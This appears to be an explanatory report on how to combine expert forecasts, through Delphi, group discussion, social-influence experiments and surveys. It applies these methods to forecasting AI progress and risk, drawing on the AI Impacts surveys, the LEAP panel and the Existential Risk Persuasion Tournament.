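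So discussion didn't stop aggregation from working. But the algorithm used a steady supply of resolved questions to estimate which forecasters were reliable. A panel forecasting AI progress would have few of those, and may have to use something like the simple mean, which was less accurate than the market. More encouragingly for AI forecasting, the polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions, although the long questions in this tournament lasted only months.

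The superforecaster teams in the table don't show what teamwork adds, because no similar group worked alone. Mellers and colleagues put the 60 best performers from the first year in five teams of 12. These forecasters were more skilled than ordinary team members, had more skilled teammates and put in more effort, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6.

Teams could also be wrong together. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. It resolved "yes" after a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer on 11 December. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. These scores are equivalent to constantly forecasting about a 15% chance of "yes" for the teams and 19% for the individuals.

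### Delphi, free discussion and no contact

In some of the earliest experiments, which researchers at RAND began in 1968, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate more often than not. The experiments used about 350 almanac-style questions and 14 groups of 11 to 30 students from the University of California, Los Angeles.

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments on Delphi and counted how often it beat the alternatives.

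| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of people with no contact | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Groups that discussed freely | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

If the methods were equally good and the studies independent, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats no contact is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that it beats free discussion is weak. Counting wins also ignores the size of each advantage.

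Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so having some structure may matter more than following Delphi's particular rules. They also warn that laboratory versions differ from the original idea in how much the panellists know and what feedback they get, and they think a Delphi run to the ideal specification might do better than the laboratory record suggests. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* notes that there are few validation studies and that many of them leave out the relevant conditions, so this possibility is hard to check.

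### When people see only each other's numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) describe the best-known experiment on the dangers of social influence in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich in separate cubicles, in sessions of 12, and the students did not discuss the questions. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, five times each and earned money for being close to the truth. Between answers, the students saw nothing, the group's average, or all 12 estimates, depending on the condition.

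When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, so an observer typically had to include about one more estimate on each side for the range to contain it. The students nevertheless became more confident.

The spread shrank and the group's error didn't grow, so the average student must still have ended up closer to the truth. Whether the narrower spread counts as harm depends on who is using the answers. Someone who can give only one estimate gains from seeing the others, but an organiser who wants to know how uncertain the group is gets a misleadingly narrow range.

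Seeing other people's estimates can also make a group's average more accurate. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control condition. In the decentralised network, everyone saw the estimates of the same number of peers, while in the centralised network, everyone saw the estimates of the same central person. People in the control condition revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's. The tasks resembled trivia, such as guessing the number of gumballs in a jar.

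Becker (2018), in a dissertation with the same title, reports that the average estimate improved in decentralised networks. In centralised networks, the result depended on how accurate the central person was. The improvement occurred partly because people with more accurate first estimates tended to change them less.

The panel from the mathematics section shows how this works. Three people forecast scores of 40, 60 and 80, and the outcome is 80. They all see the mean, 60. If the person at 40 moves to 50 and the person at 80 moves only to 78, the mean rises to 62.7. If the person at 40 moves only to 42 and the person at 80 moves to 70, the mean falls to 57.3. The exchange helps only if people know roughly how much they know. They apparently do when estimating numbers of gumballs, but it is much less certain that they do when forecasting AI in 2030.

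Free discussion gives individuals more ways to dominate, because they can be talkative or persuasive as well as stubborn. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, treat a discussion as a network in which one person has gained extra influence. If that person's share of the influence is C, then

average after discussion = C × that person's estimate + (1 − C) × average of the others' estimates.

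Suppose five panellists forecast 30, 35, 40, 45 and 90, which gives a mean of 48, and one of them has half the influence in the discussion. The average after discussion is about 64 if that person forecast 90, and about 41 if that person forecast 30. If the outcome is 85, only one of the five is on the same side of the mean as the outcome. There is then an 80% chance that the dominant person will move the average away from the outcome, assuming influence is unrelated to accuracy. If the outcome is 38, four of the five are on the same side as the outcome, and discussion will probably help.

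Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát tested this idea on data from earlier experiments and in a new preregistered one. They report that discussion helped with some sets of starting estimates and hurt with others, while exchanging only numbers had a more consistent effect. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether discussion works. An organiser can't use the rule directly because nobody knows which side of the mean the true answer falls on until the question resolves.

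Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and 54 tasks. Groups did better with concentrated influence when a few people gave enormous initial estimates, and with evenly spread influence otherwise. The distribution of initial estimates is visible as soon as they are collected.

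In the Zurich data, the students' mean estimate of Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, while the true figure was 184. Across the six questions, the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only 21.3% of the time, so copying a randomly chosen student would usually have been more accurate than copying the mean.

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue could have this shape, but benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so a dominant panellist is less likely to improve the average forecast of a score. The median and the geometric mean already limit the effect of huge estimates, so an organiser who uses either doesn't need a dominant panellist for that purpose.

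*Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) found in simulations that groups did well when members' influence matched their skill and poorly otherwise. When members were similarly skilled, averaging independent answers beat discussion. A mixed panel on AI probably contains large differences in skill, but without a record of resolved forecasts, its members have to guess who is more skilled.

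### Small groups that debate

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked an audience of 5,180 at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires to answer eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People had 20 seconds for each question. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to discuss and agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

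The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. People's private second answers were, overall, even more accurate than the agreed ones.

Discussion made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups. Averaging second answers from people in different groups was therefore more accurate than averaging the same number of answers from whole groups, and cut the error by 26%. Holding separate discussions had preserved some of the variety in answers that a single large discussion might have removed.

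The agreed answers from one or two groups, however, were no better than the average of the same 5 or 10 people's first answers. The advantage appeared only with three or more groups. An organiser with 20 panellists might therefore do better to hold four separate discussions than one.

A second chance to think doesn't seem to explain the gain, because answers to the undiscussed questions improved by less than 3%. But every group discussed the same four questions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of discussion from differences between the questions. The main analysis also used only the 280 groups, out of a possible 946, with complete answer sheets. Stafford adds in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* that a minute is not long for five people to discuss anything, and that a live event reveals little about what the groups did.

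*Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2025) addressed several of these problems. The researchers put 500 people into groups of four in text chatrooms and gave each group four questions chosen at random from eight, with five minutes per question. The groups' agreed answers had 39% less error than the averages of their members' first answers. As in Buenos Aires, people improved far more on the questions they had discussed than on the others. Some of the researchers also worked on the original experiment, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

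The chat logs also showed how groups reached their answers. Some compared their first estimates and settled on something in the middle. Others broke the problem into parts, a method associated with the physicist Enrico Fermi. A group might reason that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building and that a storey is about 3.5 metres, so the tower is about 350 metres high, an overestimate of 26 metres. Groups that relied more on this method tended to have smaller errors, though the correlation was only 0.2.

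To test whether the method caused the improvement, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues randomly assigned 60 new groups either to break the problem down or to share and combine their first estimates. The groups that broke it down were more accurate, but the difference was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.04). The experiment had no groups that discussed freely.

In a third experiment, 160 people used the Fermi method, half in groups of four and half alone. Individual accuracy improved more in the groups, by 0.58 standard deviations. The researchers conclude that the method works better collectively, but the comparison favours the groups because four people who talk can average out their separate mistakes. A fairer test would compare each group's answer with the average answer of four people who had used the method separately.

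### How discussion helps and how it goes wrong

Discussion can add information when one member knows a fact that the others don't, but groups are bad at finding such facts. Mellers and colleagues cite research in which teams failed to look for information that only one member had.

Facts that everyone knows come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each person who knows a fact has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it. If all five panellists know it, the chance that it comes up is 83%. If only one does, the chance is 30%, even though this is the fact the group needs to hear. Organisers can improve the odds by collecting written reasons before the discussion and asking panellists to start with points that only one person included.

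Group members can also catch each other's mistakes. One student in Zurich gave answers a thousand times larger than the next-highest estimate, apparently after confusing metres with kilometres. Nobody could point this out because the students weren't allowed to talk, and the researchers eventually deleted the answers. Forecasters can check each other's work in this way when they share their reasons. If someone forecasts only that a benchmark score will reach 70%, a colleague has nothing to correct. If they add that "the record is 55% and scores rise by 15 points a year", the colleague can look up both claims.

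This is a good argument for discussing reasons before numbers, and the experiment with the 60 chat groups gives it some direct support. Once panellists have heard five forecasts, they can easily end the conversation by settling on a number in the middle.

Groups also defer to people who sound sure. When Navajas and colleagues repeated their experiment with 100 students, they asked the students to rate descriptions of how they had reached agreement. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" averaged 7.7 out of 10, and following whoever expressed most confidence in the debate came next, at between 6 and 7. These ratings are self-reports, and few people like to say that they just followed the most confident person.

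Deference is harmless if confident people tend to be right. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes Delphi-like experiments in which a group's final accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to give confident but wrong answers. Most of the learning came from people willing to say they were undecided. Participants were anonymous and saw very little about each other, so hiding names doesn't remove the problem.

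Resisting influence can be a sign of knowledge, so Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, proposed relying on the people who change their estimates least. Navajas and colleagues tried a version of this and six other formulas on their data, including the median and weighting by confidence. The groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the results of all seven. At least on these questions, the members had worked out something that wasn't in their first estimates.

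Double-counting is harder to notice. Suppose three panellists each give an AI milestone a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Anna reads a report that justifies doubling the odds, so she moves to 33%. Ben hears about the report from her and also moves to 33%. If Anna then treats Ben's move as fresh evidence, she doubles her odds again and reaches 50%. Carl sees two colleagues move up and raises his forecast too, so the panel is now treating one report as if it were two or more.

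Panellists who see only numbers can't tell when several of them are relying on the same source, but they can if everyone says where their evidence came from. Organisers can ask for the source of each important claim and have the facilitator point out any overlap.

The case for a private final forecast is fairly direct, since private second answers were more accurate than the agreed ones in Buenos Aires. The case for a private first forecast is less direct, because everyone in the estimation experiments gave one, which left no comparison group. The main argument for first forecasts is still that they let organisers see what the discussion changed.

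### From trivia to AI capabilities

Most of these experiments used questions whose answers could be looked up. People can estimate the Eiffel Tower's height by combining things they have seen, such as storeys and tall buildings. A group can break down a forecast of AI progress in a similar way, perhaps into growth in computing power, gains from better training methods and the effect of both on a benchmark. But nobody has seen what those will be in 2030, and a long calculation can make a group confident in a number that depends on one bad guess.

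The audience in Buenos Aires also had no reason to defend their first estimates. AI experts may have published theirs, built a research programme on them or taken a job because of them. Some know things their employers don't let them share. These differences would make discussion less useful than it was in the experiments.

Other differences suggest that experts would gain more from discussion. Members of the public have little specialist knowledge to share about the number of steps inside an obelisk, one of the questions the chat groups discussed, whereas a chip designer, an economist and a machine-learning researcher each know a lot that the others don't. Experiments on students can't show which of these effects is larger.

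The geopolitical tournament is a closer match to AI forecasting because its questions were about the future. But its forecasters had 199 questions to learn from and could see their scores on most of them within months. This let teams learn which members to listen to, and organisers learn how much weight to give each one's forecasts. A panel forecasting AI capabilities five or ten years ahead gets little of this feedback.

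Researchers could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning panellists to discuss their AI forecasts or work alone, and asking both groups to predict benchmark results six months ahead. They would need to repeat it over several years, because in a single year of unusually fast progress, whichever group happened to make higher forecasts would be more accurate on almost every benchmark.

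## Surveys and panels in which experts forecast separately

Most of the large collections of expert forecasts about AI come from people who never discussed the questions with each other. The organisers send everyone the same questions and combine their separate answers. This is cheap enough to do with hundreds or even thousands of people, and no confident panelist can sway the others. But the experts can't correct each other's arithmetic or mention a paper that the rest have missed.

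### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which goes to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In October 2023, 2,778 of them took part, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). That was about four times as many as in 2022, because the organisers recruited from six publication venues instead of two. AI Impacts released a 2024 edition in September 2026, about two years after collecting the answers.

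The questions barely change between editions, so readers can compare the results. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and many researchers probably changed their minds. But the 2023 survey also drew on four more venues, and most of its respondents hadn't taken part in the 2022 survey. The thirteen-year shift therefore reflects both changes of opinion and changes in who answered.

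Even a single edition of a survey needs a lot of processing before it yields a date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that respondents give three pairs of numbers for each milestone, each pair consisting of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement.

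Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50. These answers don't show when the chance reaches 50%. If the yearly chance stays the same as it was between years 20 and 50, it will take about 69 years. It will take far longer if the researcher thinks the milestone will either come within 50 years or need ideas that nobody will have for centuries. The analyst has to choose a curve without knowing which view the researcher holds.

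Researchers who answered the 2016 survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who didn't. Murphy and colleagues note that people with these traits were more optimistic about when human-level AI would arrive, and that surveys of this kind haven't usually reweighted their results to correct for this. Respondents also received the same payment regardless of how accurate their forecasts were.

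### How LEAP recruits and pays its panel

Murphy and colleagues designed LEAP with these weaknesses in mind. They wanted to include the people a policymaker would be likely to consult, not only computer scientists, so they drew up lists for four groups.

| Group | Main sources | People on the lists | Completed at least one survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited AI researchers, lead authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 (8.5%) |
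| Economists | Most-cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of US economists | 773 | 66 (8.5%) |
| Industry | Contributors to leading models, technical staff at well-funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 (3.5%) |
| Policy | Research staff at think tanks | 881 | 96 (10.9%) |

The full panel of 339 experts also includes people who joined in other ways, such as through recommendations from other invitees. Grouped by current workplace, it has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The median computer scientist has 7,100 citations, 54 of the economists are professors, and 20 of the industry panelists work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

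The same surveys go to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the public group had already taken part in demanding forecasting studies, so they are probably more patient with such studies than the average American.

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years, with a wave of five or six questions roughly every month. The first three waves covered general progress, AI in science, and adoption. The fourth covered AI's effect on AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the wave covered this topic because some experts think this effect could set off an explosion in capabilities.

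Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. The median time per survey is 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for the public. If everyone answered every survey, these payments would total about $870,000 a year, before prizes. Forecasters can win prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules, and for good rationales.

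Some experts drop out even when they are paid. The number completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only another 4% before the third. If the experts who leave think differently from those who stay, the panel's median will shift even if nobody changes their mind.

LEAP's organisers had also run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where debate generally hadn't resolved the disagreements. For LEAP, they gave up teams and discussion to get a forecast from every panelist on all or nearly all questions. That makes it much easier to compare people's accuracy, because nobody can improve their record by answering only the easy questions.

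Panelists who work alone aren't fully independent, because they all read the same background notes and see the same baseline figures. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the panelists' errors more alike.

### Correcting for who responds

Only about 7% of the people on LEAP's lists completed a survey. They roughly resembled the other 93% in experience and citations, but were more likely to have ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Among respondents, 28% had such ties, compared with 14% of invitees. The definition of ties is broad and includes anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has received money from the movement.

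Murphy and colleagues corrected for this with raking, a standard method in political polling. It adjusts people's weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the weighted panel is close to the target on all of them. The characteristics included age, gender, continent, education, experience, ties to Effective Altruism and employment at a top AI lab. The four professional groups count equally.

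The headline results hardly changed, and the median change to the experts' forecasts was zero in each of the three waves. Forecasts on a few questions shifted noticeably, the largest by 0.38 standard deviations.

This is reassuring, but it partly reflects the arithmetic of reweighting. Reducing the share of people with ties to Effective Altruism from 28% to 14% means giving each of them a weight of one half and everyone else a weight of about 1.2. If people with ties gave a milestone an 80% chance on average and the rest gave it 60%, that 20-point gap would lower the panel's mean only from 65.6% to 62.8%.

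The shortage of people from top AI labs is more worrying. They made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, and raking raises their share to 16% by counting each about twice. That works if the lab employees who answered think like the ones who didn't. But if the people who know most about unreleased models are also the least free to take part, weighting their colleagues more heavily won't capture what they know.

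### What the experts expect, and how far they agree

The table shows three of LEAP's questions from 2025.

| Question | Median expert | Middle half of experts' central estimates | Share of variance from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 9% to 30% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 10% to 40% | 47% |
| Sales of recently approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% | 52% |

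Across all the questions that asked for ranges, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variance and disagreement between them for 51%. If every expert on a question with that split adopted the same central estimate but kept a range of the same width, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast would fall by only about 30%. A discussion that produced complete agreement on the central estimate would therefore leave most of the spread in place, unless it also made the experts more certain.

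The share of variance due to disagreement doesn't change consistently with the time horizon. For work hours, it rose from 35% in forecasts for 2025 to 47% for 2030. For drug sales, it fell from 59% for 2027 to 52% for 2040. Among the public, disagreement made up 63% of the variance across all questions.

### Whether different kinds of expert disagree

LEAP found little evidence for the common assumptions that economists are sceptical about AI and that employees of AI companies are enthusiastic about it. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20.

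The groups are small, however. If computer scientists and economists really differed by a third of a standard deviation, samples of 76 and 68 would detect the difference only about half the time. LEAP can rule out a large difference between the professions but not a modest one.

This suggests that recruiting people with a mix of job titles doesn't guarantee a mix of opinions, because most of the disagreement is within each profession. To get the full range of views, organisers may do better to recruit by opinion, for instance by asking invitees to name people they disagree with, as LEAP did. Murphy and colleagues also plan to look for "schools of thought", clusters of panelists who give similar answers across many questions.

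The differences between experts and the other two groups were larger. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and more in 21%. Superforecasters did not differ significantly from experts in 69%, and where they did, they usually expected less progress. On driverless cars, the median forecast was 8% among superforecasters, 12% among the public and 20% among experts. The exception was drug discovery, where superforecasters expected 45% of sales by 2040 and experts expected 25%.

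Who belongs on the panel also depends on the question. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026) reports a survey of foreign policy specialists about AI and the global order in 2035. They know a lot about how governments behave, and almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep up with AI, but their views on how capable the models will be deserve less weight.

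### Asking the same people again

A panel can show who changed their mind, which a series of separate surveys mostly can't. LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of the writer Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale", according to how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 one of the century, like electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, like agriculture.

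The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part in both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Two surveys of different people would have shown the small rise in the average, but not how many individuals had lowered their forecasts. Some of the movement may be noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice to a question this broad.

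The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half over nine months, from 0.36 levels to 0.17, although nobody had held a debate. If the organisers had held one, they could easily have concluded that it narrowed the gap. News about AI may have moved both groups. Superforecasters could also have seen the experts' forecasts, because LEAP publishes its results and lets panelists compare their answers with other people's.

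### An open survey

The AI Digest's yearly survey is much cheaper to run because it is open to anyone and uses no sampling lists. In 2025, 421 people answered, most of whom had heard about it on the social network X or through the AI Digest's newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. Of the 73% who reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less.

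They also had unusual views. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The AI Impacts survey of 2023, which used nearly the same definition, produced a forecast of 2047. Some of the 17-year gap may reflect news that arrived between the two surveys, but a newsletter about rapid AI progress also tends to attract readers who expect it.

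Weighting can't correct for who chose to respond, because there is no list of invitees to compare the respondents with. The survey's median describes the views of these respondents, and recruiting through a different newsletter could have produced a different median.

A skewed crowd can still forecast well. This group's median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The group also included some very good forecasters, including the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third. An open survey with a public leaderboard may be a good choice for someone who wants accurate short-run forecasts and doesn't need to know what the profession as a whole believes.

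The survey made ranges optional, and only 35% to 39% of the people who answered a given benchmark, revenue or public-opinion question gave a valid one. They may be the respondents who think hardest about uncertainty, so their ranges are poor evidence of how sure the others were. The number of respondents also fell from 380 on the first benchmark to 317 on the last questions.

### Forecasts that depend on how fast AI improves

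LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if a recent trend continued. The lower figure may reflect expectations about something other than AI, such as a recession, and two panelists could agree on 2% for quite different reasons.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by also asking what economic outcomes to expect if AI reaches a given level of progress. This is useful if, for example, two economists both expect annual growth of 2.5%.

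| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First economist | 10% | 7% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Second economist | 50% | 3% | 2% | 2.5% |

Two economists can make the same economic forecast for different reasons. One might think rapid AI progress is unlikely but would transform the economy, while the other thinks it's quite likely but would have little economic effect. An ordinary survey would record perfect agreement, though their forecasts will move far apart if AI improves quickly.

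In the economists' study, experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. Better capability forecasts would therefore resolve only a small part of the disagreement about growth and jobs. A panel discussing the economy should probably spend most of its time on the effects of highly capable AI.

A weakness of conditional forecasts is that nobody can score the ones that assumed rapid progress if it doesn't happen. Forecasters with strange views about an unlikely scenario will therefore probably never be shown to be wrong.

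### What makes a rationale useful

In a good rationale, the forecaster names the data, states the trend or base rate, and explains why the forecast departs from it, so that a reader can reconstruct the forecast. If the forecast turns out wrong, the forecaster can see which of these was mistaken.

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems is a good one to practise on. These are seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Panelists gave the chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one. A useful rationale might run as follows:

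- **Data:** mathematicians solved one of the seven problems in the first 25 years.
- **Trend:** if that rate continues, the chance of another solution is about 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040.
- **Reasons to depart from it:** AI may speed up the work, which raises all three figures. People might also solve a problem without much help from AI, which lowers them.

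The experts' median forecasts were 10%, 20% and 60%. The first two match the old rate exactly, as though the experts expected AI to contribute to any solution but not to make one more likely before 2030. The match could be a coincidence, but many panelists with low forecasts mentioned the one-in-seven record, while most of those with high forecasts either ignored it or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.

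Some published rationales come close to this standard. One LEAP expert wrote that FrontierMath scores had been rising by about 5 points every couple of months, and expected the rise to speed up as scores approached 50%, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Scores rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, or 4 points every two months. The expert's figure was a little too high, but the rationale is clear enough for a reader to check and correct it.

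Other explanations contain nothing a reader can check. One LEAP expert wrote about another question, "Rapid progress scenario is unhinged." In the AI Digest survey, people with low forecasts for RE-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark, tended to offer remarks such as "this was a naive guess". Those with mid-range forecasts often cited past rates of improvement without naming their data, and got different answers from one another.

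Only about a tenth of the 317 people who answered the AI Digest's revenue question gave a rationale for their forecast, and most of the rationales were too vague to show which kind of revenue the forecaster meant.

LEAP collected much more text, with over 600,000 words from experts and superforecasters in the first three waves. The average expert rationale was 92 words long, which is enough for a data source, a trend and a reason, but not for much evidence behind any of them. Superforecasters wrote longer rationales, with 47% over 100 words compared with 25% of the experts'.

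A long rationale can still fail to justify a forecast. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* criticizes the "vertically stacked arguments" in a project on AI risk. A list of arguments for and against leaves out how much each one moved the forecast, which is what another forecaster would most need to know.

LEAP awards prizes for good rationales but keeps the criteria secret so that panelists can't game them. This also makes it harder for panelists to learn what a good rationale looks like. The organisers could ask everyone for a data source, a trend and a reason for departing from that trend, and still keep the detailed scoring criteria secret.

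### Disagreements that a survey can't test

The rationales on the Millennium Prize question suggest several reasons for the wide range of forecasts. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Most of those with low forecasts didn't mention it, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. Those who didn't mention it may not have heard it, in which case a colleague could have changed their forecasts by passing it on. Alternatively, they may have thought it not worth discussing.

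Panelists also interpreted the question differently. Those with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI as "substantial", while those with low forecasts required a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without AI. Some in the second group pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible. An organiser could clarify both points in a few minutes.

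Other disagreements look harder to resolve. One mathematician on the panel thought current systems couldn't do deeply creative work, while most forecasters who gave high estimates believed steady improvements to existing models would be enough. People on both sides had seen the same competition results and benchmark scores but drew opposite conclusions.

For the end of 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a chance of 10% or less and another quarter gave 50% or more. Their separate answers measure that gap precisely, but can't show how much of it discussion would remove. Some of the gap may come from missing facts and different interpretations, which discussion might resolve, and some from beliefs about AI that the experts would still hold after discussion.

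## Tournaments and organised debates about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether forecasters still disagree about AI after hearing each other's arguments, first in a large tournament in 2022 and then in a small debate in 2023. The tournament covered many threats to humanity, while the debate was about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Both also included questions about AI capabilities, on which participants often disagreed less.

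### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, and others in nuclear weapons, biological threats or risks to humanity in general. Participants estimated the chances of various disasters and answered dozens of shorter-term questions.

Over four stages, participants moved from private forecasts to teams that mixed superforecasters with experts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and also rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions that can't be settled for decades, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Karger and colleagues had argued a few months earlier that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy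 comes slowly.

Each team summarised its members' arguments in writing. Members who expected advanced AI earlier pointed to recent progress and to the steady gains from building larger models. Those who expected it later replied that these gains might stop, that training data might run out and that past forecasters had a poor record. They also argued that AI systems generalise badly, and others cited Gato, a DeepMind model that could do many different tasks, in response. One member suggested that humanity might live in a simulation in which nobody can build artificial general intelligence.

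### How far the capability forecasts converged

Hadshar reports how much the spread of forecasts on two questions about capabilities changed during the tournament. The first question was when a single system would pass the four tests for "advanced AI" described earlier. The second was how probable it was that Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists.

The last column of the table shows roughly how much the standard deviations of two separate groups of that size would typically differ by chance (in 95% of cases) if both came from the same bell-shaped population.

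| Group and question | People answering | Change in standard deviation | Range expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, advanced AI | 32 to 34 | −38% | −30% to +42% |
| Superforecasters, Bostrom | 27 to 32 | −42% | −31% to +45% |
| AI experts, advanced AI | 9 | +35% | −52% to +110% |
| AI experts, Bostrom | 5 | +207% | −68% to +210% |

The superforecasters probably did converge. The experts' figures are almost no evidence either way, even though their spread tripled. The measure is imperfect because mostly the same people answered both times, which reduces the noise, and a few very late dates can increase it.

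In a group of nine, one expert can noticeably widen the spread of forecasts. Suppose the experts expect advanced AI in 2032, 2035, 2038, 2042, 2046, 2050, 2055, 2062 and 2075. If the last expert changes their forecast to 2093 and the others keep theirs, the standard deviation rises by about 35% but the median stays at 2046. Such a change would not show that debate had polarised the experts.

Dropouts could also have affected the spread. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

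At the end, the AI experts' median date for advanced AI was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The AI experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

### Little movement on long-run risk

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views on the long-run threats, even among the most active participants.

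The organisers compared the people most and least worried about AI and found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run questions. The experts forecast that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters forecast 2035, a modest gap given how much the two groups disagreed about extinction.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to embarrass them soon. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how much risk others would see.

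The pattern of extreme long-run forecasts can also be explained without bias. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after it far exceeds human abilities would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. And if distance from the results encourages bias, it should affect low forecasts such as 0.38% as well, because they can't be checked soon either.

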